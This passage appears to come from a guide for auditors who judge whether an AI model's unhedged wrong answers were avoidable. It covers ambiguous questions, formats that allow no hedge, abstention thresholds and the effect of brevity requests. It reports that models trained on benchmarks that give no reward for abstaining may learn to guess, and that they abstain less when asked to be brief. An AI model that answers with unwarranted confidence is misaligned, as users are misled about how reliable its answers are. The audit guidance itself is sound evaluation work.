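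#### An ambiguous question

If the samples agree once the question specifies the film or the book, the reply's only fault is that it didn't say which one its date referred to. If the samples for the film still conflict, the reply is also at fault for not hedging.

The auditor has to decide how most users would read the question. If nearly all of them would take it to be about the book, the answer wasn't wrong.

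#### No room for a hedge

The low agreement shows that the model was unsure, but the form had no way to record that. The designer could add an "unsure" option or collect a confidence figure alongside the letter.

A score that doesn't reward hedging still allows it, unlike a format that forbids it. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four of the best-known benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, give no reward for abstaining. A model trained to do well on such tests may learn to guess. That helps explain an unhedged wrong answer in an ordinary chat, but it doesn't excuse the answer, because the user would have accepted a hedge.

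Some formats allow abstention but leave little room for a hedge. Under the AA-Omniscience prompt printed in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the model should give "JUST the answer" or say that it doesn't know. For such formats, the auditor should use the threshold for abstaining, which is 0.5 under the Omniscience Index. An answer with a 60% chance of being right is therefore acceptable, but at 35% the model should have said "I don't know".

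A request for brevity is harder to judge. The model can still write "probably 1912", but the request can change how it behaves. When Moon asked models to keep replies short, average abstention at a stated threshold of 0.75 fell from 20% to 9%, although "I don't know" is as short as most answers. An unhedged wrong answer to such a request can still be an avoidable failure, and the auditor should repeat the question without the request to see whether the model then hedges.
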